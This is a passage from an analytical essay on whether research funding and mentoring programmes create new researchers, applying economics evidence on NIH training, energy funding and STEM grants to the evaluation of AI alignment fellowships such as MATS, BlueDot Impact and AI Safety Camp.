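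Some selection probably remains here too, because seven other elite schools were also reading applications. Someone who ended up outside the top eight may have had weaknesses that several committees noticed but MIT's ranking did not reflect. The estimate also includes the effects of everything that comes with an elite doctorate, such as advisers, courses, funding and a better chance of a first job that leaves time for research. Even so, the two economics studies are compatible, since getting into an excellent department may change a great deal even though moving from one to another changes little.

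### A randomised trial of two days' mentoring

None of these studies randomised anyone. The American Economic Association's CeMENT workshop did, though its mentoring is much briefer. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2020) describes it as a two-day event where senior women economists explain what it takes to succeed and help junior women build peer networks. The participants are assistant professors at universities that expect research.

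The organisers of a mentoring programme for female economists randomly assigned applicants to attend or to serve as controls (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010, *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?*). In the final evaluation, *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020) found that women who attended were more likely than the controls to stay in academia and to get tenure at one of the world's top 30 or 50 institutions for economics. Before tenure, they also had three more coauthors, 1.6 more publications and 43 more citations to those publications (Ginther and Na, 2021, *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?*).

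Those are large gains from a two-day workshop. Ginther and Na find that it raised publications even after controlling for the extra coauthors, and conclude that the information it provided helped. That control can't fully separate the effect of information from the effect of contacts, because some of the coauthors came from the workshop itself. The women also already had doctorates and research jobs. A weekend of advice may help such people get tenure but not be enough to turn a software engineer into a researcher.

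### Where the effects are large

Applicants' alternatives best explain the differences between programs, because mentoring can only keep people in research if they might otherwise have left. Many of the doctors who went to Bethesda would otherwise have spent their careers treating patients, and assistant professors who don't get tenure often leave academia. By contrast, rejected F32 applicants often found another postdoc, and many Mellon Mays fellows were already thinking about a PhD.

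Daily contact with active researchers is the next most plausible ingredient. NIH provided it, and elite economics departments provide something close to it. Mellon Mays fellows, by contrast, fit research around an undergraduate degree. The adviser's own research was also the only adviser trait that held up in the school-level analysis. No study has varied contact while holding money and prestige constant, so the separate effect of contact is unknown.

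Program length has the weakest support as a requirement, because CeMENT achieved so much in two days. It probably matters more for people who are still learning to do research. Two years at Bethesda came to roughly 4,000 working hours, about eight times as many as a three-month alignment fellowship. MATS guarantees fellows an hour a week with their mentor, or 10 to 12 hours over the main program, though many will also learn from research managers and from one another. Someone who arrives able to run experiments may need little more than that. For someone who has never done research, the Bethesda evidence supports the 6-to-12-month extension more strongly than the initial three months.

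## Does money for a topic create researchers or relabel existing ones?

NIH could choose which doctors trained at Bethesda, but a funder who puts money into a topic has less control over who works on it. If few people can do the work and training others takes years, employers will spend much of the money competing for scientists already in the field.

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found in American wage data that a significant part of any increase in government research and development spending goes into higher wages. Most of this spending is on salaries, and the supply of qualified people responds little to pay. Pay rose most for people in defence-related work, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. The article *rerouting the pork barrel* reports no such rise for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did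 little defence work. This makes a general boom in engineering a less likely explanation for the rise.

How much of the money turns into people depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage rise in the number of researchers when pay rises by 1%. If a field spends its whole budget on salaries, then roughly

growth in researchers = growth in budget × e / (1 + e)

where e is the elasticity. Take an invented field of 1,000 researchers whose budget grows by 10%. With e at 0.5, the field gains about 33 researchers and pay goes up by nearly 7%. With e at 4, it gains about 80. An evaluator who looked only at the budget would assume 100. Goolsbee calculates that, because of the higher wages, the usual estimates of how well R&D policy works may be 30 to 50% too high. Firms without federal money also have to pay the higher wages, so some of them do less research.

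This is compatible with the earlier finding that each extra government-funded trainee adds about one PhD. Universities can usually find more doctoral students, who live on modest stipends, but a physicist with ten years' experience takes far longer than a budget year to train. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, Romer criticises American policymakers for subsidising firms' demand for scientists without asking whether universities would train more of them.

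A small field can grow faster than science as a whole because it can recruit from neighbouring fields. Alignment could attract many more people even if the number who can do machine learning research is nearly fixed for the next few years. But most of the newcomers would otherwise have worked elsewhere, and other employers would have to pay more for researchers or hire fewer of them.

### Surprises in the energy budget

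Funding's effect on how many people enter a field is hard to measure because governments tend to fund topics that are already attracting students. *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?* (Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues, 2025) tries to get around this by using the difference between what the US Department of Energy requests for each technology, from solar panels to coal, and what Congress appropriates. The two amounts usually differ, and some of the gap reflects politics more than science. In 2011, for example, Congress funded an unconventional fossil fuel program that the department hadn't proposed.

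They call the gap a windfall, but they don't use all of it, because the department may ask for less than it wants when it expects Congress to be generous. They first predict each appropriation from the request, the parties in power and whether the technology is a fossil fuel. Suppose the department asks for $100 million for wind power, and Congress would typically give $110 million under those conditions. If Congress actually gives $120 million, the surprise is $10 million. They add up these surprises over several years, with less weight on older ones, and use the total as an instrumental variable for funding.

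Some technologies also get larger surprises than others year after year. The paper corrects for this by shuffling the surprises at random among technologies and years many times and calculating how much each technology would have received on average. Only the difference between this average and the actual funding counts toward the estimate.

In preliminary results they presented as slides in May 2025, 10% more funding leads to 2 to 4% more dissertations on a technology (an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.4). This elasticity measures the response to funding, not to pay as in the formula above. Each extra dissertation costs $3 million to $6 million, which is more than the cost per PhD in the astronomy figures, though here too most of the money was presumably meant for research. Only 40 to 60% of the department's research funding goes to higher education.

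The method assumes that Congress knows no more than the department about which technologies are promising. Lobbying could make that assumption false, and *Producing and Steering Researchers* (Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the causes of windfalls. A growing solar industry can afford more lobbyists, and it also hires more people with doctorates in solar energy. Students would then be following the jobs, but the estimate would attribute their choice to the appropriation. The slides include a question for colleagues about whether the windfalls are convincing, and describe the instrument as weak, meaning that it predicts funding too loosely to give reliable estimates.

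### What counts as an energy dissertation?

Dissertations are useful for measuring new entry into a field because most students are choosing a specialty for the first time, whereas counts of patents or papers mix newcomers with established people who have switched. But a student who writes about batteries because of a grant might otherwise have written about computer chips. In that case, battery research gains a newcomer without any increase in the total number of PhDs. Data on whether dissertations on neighbouring topics fell when battery funding rose would show how often this happens.

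The count itself could also be inaccurate. Dugoua and colleagues count any dissertation whose title, abstract or other description contains a term such as "photovoltaic". They tested their word list on patents, which have official technology codes. The list matched only 36% of the patents with energy codes, and 62% of the patents it matched had such a code. It may do better or worse on dissertations.

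Errors like these do little harm if their rate stays constant. If the list always misses two-thirds of solar dissertations, a 10% increase in real ones still raises the count by 10%. The errors do much more harm if funding changes the words people use. Suppose students write 100 dissertations a year on thin semiconductor films, which are useful in solar cells and many other devices. In a normal year, 40 of them mention solar cells. Funding for solar research then rises by 50%, and 46 mention solar cells, though all 100 students do the same research they would have done anyway. The count has risen by 15%, an elasticity of about 0.3, which is in the middle of the range Dugoua and colleagues report. Relabelling on this scale wouldn't require dishonesty, since the films really are useful in solar cells.

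Some evidence suggests that the dissertation count reflects more than relabeling. Technologies with a 10% larger stock of dissertations have about 6 to 9% more patents, though anything that makes a technology promising would increase both.

Money can also expand a topic without anybody entering it. In *Induced innovation, inventors, and the energy transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2025) found that when natural gas becomes more expensive, making clean electricity more profitable, most of the additional clean inventions come from people who were already inventing clean technologies. New inventors responded less than their usual share of patents would suggest. They also reported in the paper's 2023 draft that very few inventors hold patents in both clean and dirty energy, so not many seem to have moved between them. A higher gas price differs from a grant, and firms may respond to it through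 the staff they already have. Still, more papers on a funded topic don't necessarily mean that more people are working on it.

### Moving scientists who already have a topic

*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) examines whether grants change what established scientists study. Popp and colleagues matched scientists who received Department of Energy or NSF grants with similar scientists who didn't, then compared the text of both groups' publications with the topic of the grant. After the award, the funded scientists' work moved closer to the topic than that of the matched scientists.

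The shift was largest for the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a branch of the Department of Energy that seeks out scientists new to clean energy. The NSF's general calls for proposals produced a smaller shift. One reason may be that newcomers' research can change more. A scientist who has worked on batteries for 20 years is already on the topic, so a program that funds such people will show little redirection, however useful its grants are.

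Matching can't rule out that some funded scientists were already changing direction. Someone who has decided to move into clean energy is more likely to apply for a clean energy grant, while a matched scientist with the same past publications may have no such plan. Rejected applicants to the same call would be a better comparison, because they also wanted to move. Grant holders also have to produce papers on the subject they promised to study, so a funder should check what they publish after the grant ends.

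This comparison leaves out the subjects that established researchers move away from when they take up a new priority. The Sloan Foundation, which funded research by Popp and Daniel Acuna on this question, points out this drawback.

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves, but NIH also sets money aside for particular topics and invites applications. Myers looked at which scientists applied to these calls, how much money was on offer, and how close each call was to the scientist's published work. Closeness affected who applied far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of closeness had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

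Getting a scientist to choose a topic one standard deviation less similar to their existing work takes about four times as much funding. The abstract of a 2018 draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year and calls the move "a qualitatively small difference". Myers's online appendix gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be closer to that work than testing a DNA vaccine against the monkey version of HIV, by about one standard deviation. The virologist would need about four times the expected grant money to choose the HIV vaccine.

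Expected money is the amount of a grant multiplied by the chance of getting it. In principle, a funder could quadruple it by raising a scientist's chance of success from 20% to 80% instead of making each grant four times as large. But the funder would then have to approve most applicants or persuade most of them not to apply.

These costs may be higher than alignment funders would face. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, while machine learning researchers can often study safety with the computers and much of the code they already use. NIH staff also told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, and scientists may have been avoiding those topics for good reasons. It should be cheaper to move people toward a topic they already find interesting. On the other hand, machine learning researchers can earn a great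 deal outside alignment, which virologists mostly can't do outside virology.

Targeted money can be worthwhile even when switching costs are high. The 2018 draft concluded that targeted and open grants had quite similar costs and benefits. In the published version, Myers finds that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost.

When a funder announces money for a topic, the first applicants will be the people whose work is already closest to it. They are the cheapest to attract, and their work will change the least. ARPA-E's results suggest that a funder can counteract this by looking for newcomers, but it should expect to pay more for each one.

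### Changing discipline before the doctorate

According to an opinion piece in Undark (2025), scientists who change fields also face a "pivot penalty", as papers further from an author's established area have systematically lower impact. The piece attributes part of this penalty to the difficulty of acquiring expertise in a new field. If lost expertise and contacts were the whole explanation, people who switched before they had either should face little penalty.

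Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, tested this with all 171,347 PhD applications to one large public university between 2013 and 2023. About 38.5% of applicants wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. The researchers measured the distance between the two subjects by comparing the text of published abstracts from each. An applicant who made a change of average size was 0.8 percentage points less likely to be admitted than a similar applicant who stayed in the same subject, against a base rate of 15%. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale has about the same effect.

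The disadvantage after admission was larger. At any given point in the doctorate, students who had made an average change were 10.7% less likely to graduate than those who hadn't. Some may have taken longer, and others may never have finished. Their research didn't make up for this, since they had about as many publications and citations as other students and were no more likely to be among the most successful.

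Selection could have hidden part of the disadvantage of coming from another field. If admissions committees held outsiders to a higher standard, those who got in must have been unusually strong in other ways, and they still graduated more slowly. But if some of them brought a useful idea from physics into biology, other people may have gotten most of the benefit, and the university's comparison of individual students' careers would miss it.

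An applicant with a recommendation from someone who had published in the new field faced only about a quarter of the admission penalty. This difference was not statistically significant on the study's main measure of distance, but it was on the two alternatives. Such a letter might reassure the committee, or the applicants who get one might already have started working in the new field. If the letter does reassure the committee, a short alignment fellowship could help a mathematician or philosopher get into a machine learning doctorate even if it taught the fellow very little.

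Moving from machine learning to alignment usually means changing topic within computer science, which is a smaller change than most of the moves in this study. The findings are more relevant to programs that recruit from mathematics, physics or philosophy, whose fellows may need more time before anyone can fairly judge their work.

### More science degrees, hardly any more scientists

Money can also get people into a subject without keeping them there. Between 2006 and 2011, the SMART Grant (National Science and Mathematics Access to Retain Talent) paid low-income American undergraduates up to $8,000 over their last two years of college if they kept up their grades and majored in an eligible subject, usually a science. *Incentivizing STEM participation* (Blume-Kohout and Scott, 2022) examines whether these students then worked in STEM.

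The national survey they used didn't record who received the grant, so they looked at graduates who had some kind of grant or scholarship and whose parents had no bachelor's degree, a group that overlaps heavily with low-income students. They compared the change in this group's choices after the program began with the change among other graduates (a difference-in-differences design). The share who majored in STEM rose by seven percentage points. Nearly all the increase came from students with a parent who had attended some college without earning a bachelor's degree.

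Among those who majored in STEM, however, the share who later worked in a STEM occupation fell by 8.9 points. Blume-Kohout and Scott checked whether the new majors wanted different things from a job, such as security or a chance to contribute to society, but adjusting for these preferences made the drop slightly larger. Many of the students chose life sciences, which often lead to medical careers, yet the drop was still 7.1 points when health professions counted as STEM work.

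Rough arithmetic shows what this means for 100 graduates in the group:

| | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| STEM majors | 18.2 | 25.2 |
| Share of them working in STEM | 54.2% | 45.3% |
| STEM majors working in STEM | 9.9 | 11.4 |

Seven additional STEM majors produced 1.5 more people in STEM work. If the students who would have majored in STEM anyway took STEM jobs at the same rate as before, only about one in five of the additional majors took one. A program that reported how many students it had brought into science would not have captured most of this drop-off.

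The evidence is weaker than these figures make it look. Blume-Kohout and Scott estimated that STEM employment rose by 0.7 points across the whole group, including people with other degrees. The margin of error was about six points either way, so the true effect could be a loss, or it could be a gain of nearly seven points. The 8.9-point drop was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

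The estimate of a seven-point rise in majors may also be too high. The unadjusted shares imply a rise of only about three points. Earlier studies compared students just above and below the income limit. They found no effect at Ohio's public universities. At public universities in Texas, the share of third-year students in eligible majors was about three points higher, with no increase in eligible degrees. At Brigham Young University, a private institution, the rise in majors was about ten points. But those studies measured the effect on students near the limit, whose families earned more than those of most students the program was meant for.

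An alignment fellowship can have the same problem if it pays well and looks good on a CV. Someone who joins mainly for those reasons counts as a success when the program ends, and again if their first job has "safety" in its title, but may leave the field as soon as they get a better offer.

### Telling redirection from relabelling

A capable machine learning researcher who moves to safety work can be worth more to alignment than a newcomer, because the researcher already knows how to run experiments and can perhaps supervise others within a year. The loss to other fields depends on the job the researcher leaves. It is small if an advertising company replaces one engineer with another, but could be serious if a hospital loses the only person who understands its diagnostic software. People who think AI is advancing too quickly might see a further benefit if the researcher had been making models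 more capable.

If a grant only leads researchers to rename work they would have done anyway, the funder gets no additional research for the money, even if the work was useful for safety all along. The new label may help other people find the work, which has some value, but a three-year grant is a poor way to make research easier to find.

Job titles can't distinguish new researchers from relabeled existing ones, especially at an AI company where one team may work on both safety and commercial products. A before-and-after comparison of publications, like the energy study by Popp and colleagues, could distinguish them much better.

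An evaluator would start with a fixed set of papers that experts agree are alignment research, all from before the funding began. They would next collect what each funded researcher published in, for example, the three years before the award and the three years after, and do the same for similar applicants who weren't funded. Software can then score how similar each paper is to the fixed set.

The choice of software matters. Myers used a measure developed for biomedical articles, which can be written in simplified form as

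similarity of a and b = sum over topics of (weight in a × weight in b)

where a topic gets more weight in a document if it comes up often there and is rare elsewhere. That works well for finding papers on an obscure virus. It works badly for detecting relabelling, because a fashionable new phrase is rare at first and so carries a lot of weight. Two papers that both keep saying "AI alignment" would look close even if one were about image compression.

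The evaluator should therefore score everything twice, once with all the words and once without the words that only announce a purpose, such as "safety", "alignment" and "trustworthy". Invented results, on a scale from 0 to 1, might look like this:

| | Change in similarity, all words | Change in similarity, purpose words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Redirected researcher | +0.30 | +0.24 |
| Relabelled researcher | +0.20 | +0.02 |
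| Similar applicants without funding | +0.06 | +0.02 |

Subtracting the unfunded applicants' change corrects for drift in the whole field's vocabulary. After this correction, the redirected researcher has moved by 0.24 on all words and 0.22 without the purpose words. The relabelled researcher has moved by 0.14 on all words and 0 without the purpose words. A funder who used only the all-words figures would credit the relabelled researcher with more than half as much movement as the redirected one.

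Another way to check for relabelling is to compare different parts of a paper. Authors explain why their work matters in the abstract and introduction, and describe what they did in the methods and experiments. If only the introductions have moved toward alignment, relabelling is the more likely explanation. References help too, although adding a few citations takes almost no effort.

The evaluator should choose the list of purpose words before looking at the results, since a long enough list can hide anyone's change. "Deception," for example, might be a label in one paper and the thing the experiment measures in another. The evaluator should also test the method on people whose history is already clear, such as researchers who left a product team to join a safety group.

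Its most serious weakness is that researchers can change direction without changing their methods. Suppose a researcher has spent years locating the parts of a language model that store facts about geography, and now uses the same technique to test whether a model internally represents its own answer as false. The code, the statistics and most of the methods section could be identical. Software might classify this as relabelling, though the new question may be what the funder wanted to pay for.

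People have to judge such cases. A funder could give specialists pairs of papers by the same author, with dates and purpose words removed, and ask whether the research question has changed and whether the later paper would help make AI systems safe. Two specialists should read each pair independently, because if they often disagree, the line between redirection and relabelling is too unclear for a precise count. Fifty pairs would be enough to show whether relabelling is rare or common. A grant holder could raise a similarity score by asking a language model to rewrite an abstract, but human readers are harder to fool this way.

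None of this works for fellows in their early twenties who have never published. They have no earlier work to relabel, so relabeling is mostly a concern with grants to established researchers. For young fellows, the evaluator could compare later papers with the plans in their applications, including what they said they would do if rejected. The SMART Grant points to a different risk, that young fellows will do alignment research while the money lasts and then leave.

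## What do alignment programs know about their own alumni?

Most former fellows have a public profile, so a program can find out fairly easily who stayed in the field after their funding ended. Programs report that most did. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* puts the share of alumni working in AI alignment, transparency and security at 75%, a little below the 80% that MATS gave earlier. This count is broader than the alignment workforce, because MATS also takes fellows for policy, biosecurity and founding organisations. MATS doesn't explain how it calculated the figure or how many of its 631 participants the figure covers.

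### Who answers the surveys?

MATS published a much more detailed analysis in September 2024. It surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78%.

A response rate of 46% means that about 157 people could have replied. The true share working on alignment would be 36% if none of the 85 who didn't reply did so, and 90% if all of them did. The first case is far too pessimistic, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer questions about it, so the true share is probably below the 78% found among those who replied.

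The number of alumni who went into AI capabilities, meaning work to make AI systems more powerful, gives some sign of this. Only one of the 72 respondents reported doing so, compared with 56 in alignment. MATS staff have since used career data collected over time to put the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs among alumni at eight to one. Later cohorts may have joined AI companies more often, and safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work in any case. One of the three early alumni whom MATS eventually listed under capabilities gave the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic".

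The 29% who worked independently are also hard to classify. Some had grants and some presumably lived on savings, so not all of them had alignment research as their main paid work. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short grants too stressful to continue with. MATS later reported on the spring 2024 extension, in which fellows continue their projects after the main program. Its figures cover 18 people from a cohort of 36. Within five months, 11 of the 18 were working full-time on AI safety. Six of the 18 were doing independent research, only one worked at a technical safety organisation, and three had no job.

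MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. In a working analysis of the results, MATS gave no response rate and warned that the respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni. The analysis is rough. Its text puts 50–80% or more of respondents at AI safety organisations, while its table has 83–100% for every cohort, so neither range is safe to use. The publication figures are more informative, because they show how much depends on when someone asks:

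| Latest cohort | Respondents | Published since MATS | Paper at a top conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0–5.1 (oldest) | 20 | 85% | 50% |
| 6.0–6.1 | 23 | 74% | 43% |
| 7.0–7.1 | 30 | 73% | 30% |
| 8.0–8.1 (newest) | 33 | 36% | 18% |

The newest alumni had the least time to publish, so ranking programs by the share of alumni with a paper would favour older programs, even if they were no better.

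MATS also asked these alumni how the program had helped. In its table, skills have the most mentions (32), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from the mentor (21). MATS concluded that connections and a stronger CV ranked above skills, which holds only if the last three count as a single benefit.

An outside researcher avoided the problem of people not replying by reviewing the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS. About 80% were still in AI safety, and an estimated 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. The researcher used AI tools to extract the data, judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and advised treating the results as a rough guide. The profiles also included current fellows, who were in the field by definition. Several of the nine programs train people for policy or journalism, so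 this count too covers more than the alignment workforce.

About 11% of the 647 alumni had gone on to another fellowship. A second fellowship may be sensible training for someone who needs six months of mentoring instead of three, but it may also mean that the first didn't lead to a job. Either way, the person still counts as in the field and can later appear as a success in both programs' figures.

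### What would alumni have done otherwise?

All of these figures are estimates of p1, the share of fellows who are in the field afterwards. Programs have mostly estimated p0, the share who would have been in the field anyway, by asking alumni.

In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. MATS reported the two answers together, though someone who saw only a 30% chance that the publication would not have happened could honestly choose "possibly". The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss alignment. A fellow who would have joined the field regardless would probably have written something else there, so these answers don't show how many researchers the program added.

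MATS used a better question and better timing for its winter 2023–24 cohort of 63 people. It asked fellows at the start of the program, before gratitude could bias their answers, what they would most likely have done that winter if MATS didn't exist. About 24% said they would have done alignment research without a mentor, and 13% with one. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% would have taken classes.

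So more than a third expected to spend the winter on alignment research anyway. p0 is slightly different, because it concerns where people end up a few years later. Some of those working without a mentor might have given up, and some of the software engineers might have moved into alignment the following year. Still, the answers suggest that MATS takes both people who were already doing this work and people who had no immediate plan to.

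In the 2024 analysis, 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, compared with 35% in an earlier survey. An evaluation specialist who audited alignment programs in 2026 considers the 30% figure possibly the most significant finding in MATS's report. The specialist argues that people keen enough to do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field without help, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting that as the program's effect.

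That may be true, but willingness to come unpaid shows how little the stipend mattered to these people. The program could still have mattered a great deal. Medical students pay large sums for medical school, and hardly any of them would become doctors without it. A fellow might come unpaid because no one else is offering a mentor.

The alumni also had practical reasons for their answers. Some told MATS that they had savings, other funding or a job to return to, and MATS provided housing, food and an office on top of the stipend. MATS itself notes that they answered with hindsight, and that anyone who found the stipend too low to take part would never have become an alumnus. The 30% figure makes a high p0 somewhat more likely, but it would be more useful to ask applicants what they would do if rejected, especially if the program later checked what the rejected ones did.

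### Two attempts to count new entrants

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* compares the same people before and after the course. Of the 342 people offered places that year, 18 were already working on AI safety. By early 2024, 123 were, or 36%. Of the 105 newcomers, 20 had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 had already wanted to enter the field, and BlueDot counts the course as having sped up their entry.

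On this reading, p1 is 0.36 and p0 is about 0.30, so even by the program's own estimate, at most one in six of its alumni in the field is there because of the course.

The estimate of 20 could easily be too high. The applications described people's plans as of January 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, and many people who had never thought about AI safety began to do so. BlueDot also admits that in 2022 it didn't know who was attending sessions or doing the reading, so some of the 20 may have barely taken the course. But people who want to enter a field don't always get in, and some of the 85 might have given up without the encouragement. BlueDot received 450 applications that year, and looking up the 108 people who got no offer would have helped to settle the matter, though they were probably weaker candidates.

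AI Safety Camp, which forms small teams to work on a research project for a few weeks, paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 for an outside assessment. The evaluators, Holton and Yagudin, looked up 101 people who had taken part in three online camps. Twenty-one had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting work that grew out of the camp itself. Excluding people who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight (8% of the 101) who had plausibly changed course.

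Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from all the camps, but only 24 replied, about one in ten. Four called the camp pivotal, and eight called it a nudge in a direction they were already heading. If the camp brought in nobody among those who didn't reply, only 1.6% of participants would be new entrants. Holton and Yagudin estimated the share at 5–10%.

That estimate is far more useful to a funder than the 71% of survey respondents who were working on AI safety or had a side project in it, but it could be wrong in either direction. Some of the eight may already have been entering the field, as Holton and Yagudin acknowledge, and they had no comparison group to show how many. But their filter also excludes experienced researchers whom the camp redirected and anyone who took a safety job without publishing. Arb's directors had attended the camp themselves, and the organisers could comment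 on the draft, but the result isn't so flattering that these ties seem to have biased it much.

The camp has about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, which works out to between $6,000 and $60,000 per new researcher. That is far less than the roughly $1.2 million per additional researcher in NIH's program for young doctors. However, the comparison makes the camp look better than it should, because NIH trained its associates for two or three years, whereas people who started at the camp got most of their training elsewhere. Some of them later went through MATS, and the camp's figure leaves out what MATS spent on them.

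### Seventeen programs and no comparison group

The 2026 audit covered 17 programs, including MATS, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp and several that train people for policy work. The specialist who ran it was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs. The specialist used an AI tool for the first search, then checked each figure against the program's website.

| What the program had published | Programs out of 17 |
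|---|---|
| Outcomes for a comparison group or for rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

Some of the most impressive figures came from advertisements. LASR Labs, a London research program, said in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship, which trains people for AI policy, gave its figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, reported that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months" but didn't define an impactful role.

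Programs with more money tended to publish less detail. AI Safety Camp runs on a small budget and has never had a grant from a major funder, yet it was the only program to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. A fairly innocent explanation is that the camp had trouble raising money and needed to persuade people, while a program with satisfied funders gains little from paying for an evaluation that might embarrass it. Funders could change this by asking programs to publish outside evaluations.

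The audit could count only what was public. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times, according to MATS's leadership, but has not released the results. A grantmaker's review also may not estimate how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, since a funder might soundly judge which of two programs is the better use of money without that number.

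Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, agrees that an analysis by a capable independent team would be better than one by a program or its funder. But he thinks the team would need people with serious expertise in AI safety strategy, and that such people are hard to hire. These programs are supposed to do most of their good by reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody can observe that reduction in the near term, and the outcomes that people can observe might be badly misleading.

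This is a good argument for caution in judging how much a fellow's research is worth, but a weaker one against finding out whether the fellow would have been doing research anyway, since that doesn't require judging which research matters. Someone who knows nothing about alignment can compare the jobs of admitted and rejected applicants, which is roughly what the audit proposes.

One program, ML4Good, which runs short training camps in AI safety, responded almost at once by publishing an evaluation it had previously used only in a funding application. The evaluation includes a survey response rate, an attempt to account for people who didn't reply, and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, but not before running the camps. It has no comparison group yet but aims to include one for its next cohort. Other programs may have similar documents that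 they could release just as quickly.

### Getting people there sooner

A program that mainly accelerates people can have a high p0 and still be worth funding, which is MATS's principal defence. Kidd emphasises acceleration over conversion because learning to do research takes a long time, many people drop out, and there are few experienced researchers to learn from. Kidd expects that without MATS, a typical fellow would apply for a grant, move to a city with alignment researchers and email them hoping for a reply. Kidd also thinks AI will soon match people at most tasks, and if so, a researcher who starts this year is worth much more than one who starts next year.

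Part of this argument is about new entry. If someone who would have dropped out for lack of a mentor becomes a researcher instead, the program has added that person to the field, which is worth much more than a few months' head start. MATS's effect could therefore be larger than its stated aim suggests, but the effects of adding researchers and of giving them a head start need separate estimates.

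There is little published evidence on how much programs speed up their alumni's progress. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni reported that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Taking the lowest value in each range and zero for everyone else gives an average of about three weeks. The true average is probably higher, and the calculation leaves out people whose paper wouldn't have existed without MATS. Nobody has reported how much sooner MATS alumni started their first research job.

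Some alumni describe much larger gains. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, reckons that learning at MATS was more than three times as fast as studying alone would have been. Over a 12-week program, that would save at least 24 weeks. But MATS chose his testimonial for its website, and people are poor judges of how much time a program saves. For example, students and faculty believed that the NSF's fellowship shortened the doctorate, but fellows took as long as their peers.

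To support the claim that it gets fellows into full-time research sooner, MATS would need to know when its fellows and similar applicants it rejected each started such work. Comparing the dates would show how many months the program saved. If a much larger share of fellows than of rejected applicants were doing full-time research after three years, MATS would also have reason to claim that it brought in people who would not otherwise have entered the field.

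### Who gets the credit for Apollo Research?

Placement rates count someone who takes a junior job the same as someone who founds an organisation that employs dozens of people. Programs reasonably object that this hides their most important results. Marius Hobbhahn took part in MATS in the winter of 2022–23 and later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the program. Founders have to know and trust one another, and MATS let several of them see each other's work before they had to commit to anything.

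This is better evidence than most testimonials, because it explains how the program made the difference and comes from someone in a position to know. Another founder, Jesse Hoogland, who leads the research organisation Timaeus, makes a weaker claim. He thinks a research agenda like Timaeus's would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later.

Other programs besides MATS were involved with Apollo. The job list for AI Safety Camp that Holton and Yagudin reproduce includes two of Apollo's founders and four of its staff. Hobbhahn had also been doing safety research on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund before joining MATS, according to Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. If the camp, the grant and MATS were all necessary, a funder could correctly credit each of them with Apollo's existence, but adding up those credits would count Apollo three times.

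Economists can divide the credit using the Shapley value, which is the average of what each contributor adds on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined. If a project is worth nothing without all three of the programs behind it, whichever joins last adds the whole value. Each program is last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit. Real cases are much harder, because nobody knows what would have happened with only two of the programs.

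Kidd raised this problem in response to the camp's assessment and suggested judging each program by how well it does its own part of the training pipeline. One of the camp's organisers rejected the idea of a pipeline, because people's paths are rarely that orderly. The camp, BlueDot and MATS could all list the same independent researcher, who joined the discussion, as a success. This person had left a job to join the camp, taken BlueDot's course at the same time, gone through two phases of MATS and then received a research grant.

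A comparison group won't help much with founders, since even a large cohort may produce only one or two, too few to distinguish a real difference between fellows and rejected applicants from chance. An evaluator would do better to study each organisation separately, asking whether the founders already knew each other or had a plan, and whether anyone else was about to start something similar. The evaluator should put these questions to early staff and funders as well as founders, who may feel loyal to the program. The evaluator would also need to find out where each organisation's money and staff came from. If Apollo's funders would otherwise have paid for the same number of posts at other alignment organisations, the field gained a new line of research but no additional researchers. The evaluator should include organisations that alumni started and later closed, because counting only the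 survivors would credit the program for luck.

### Saving employers the search

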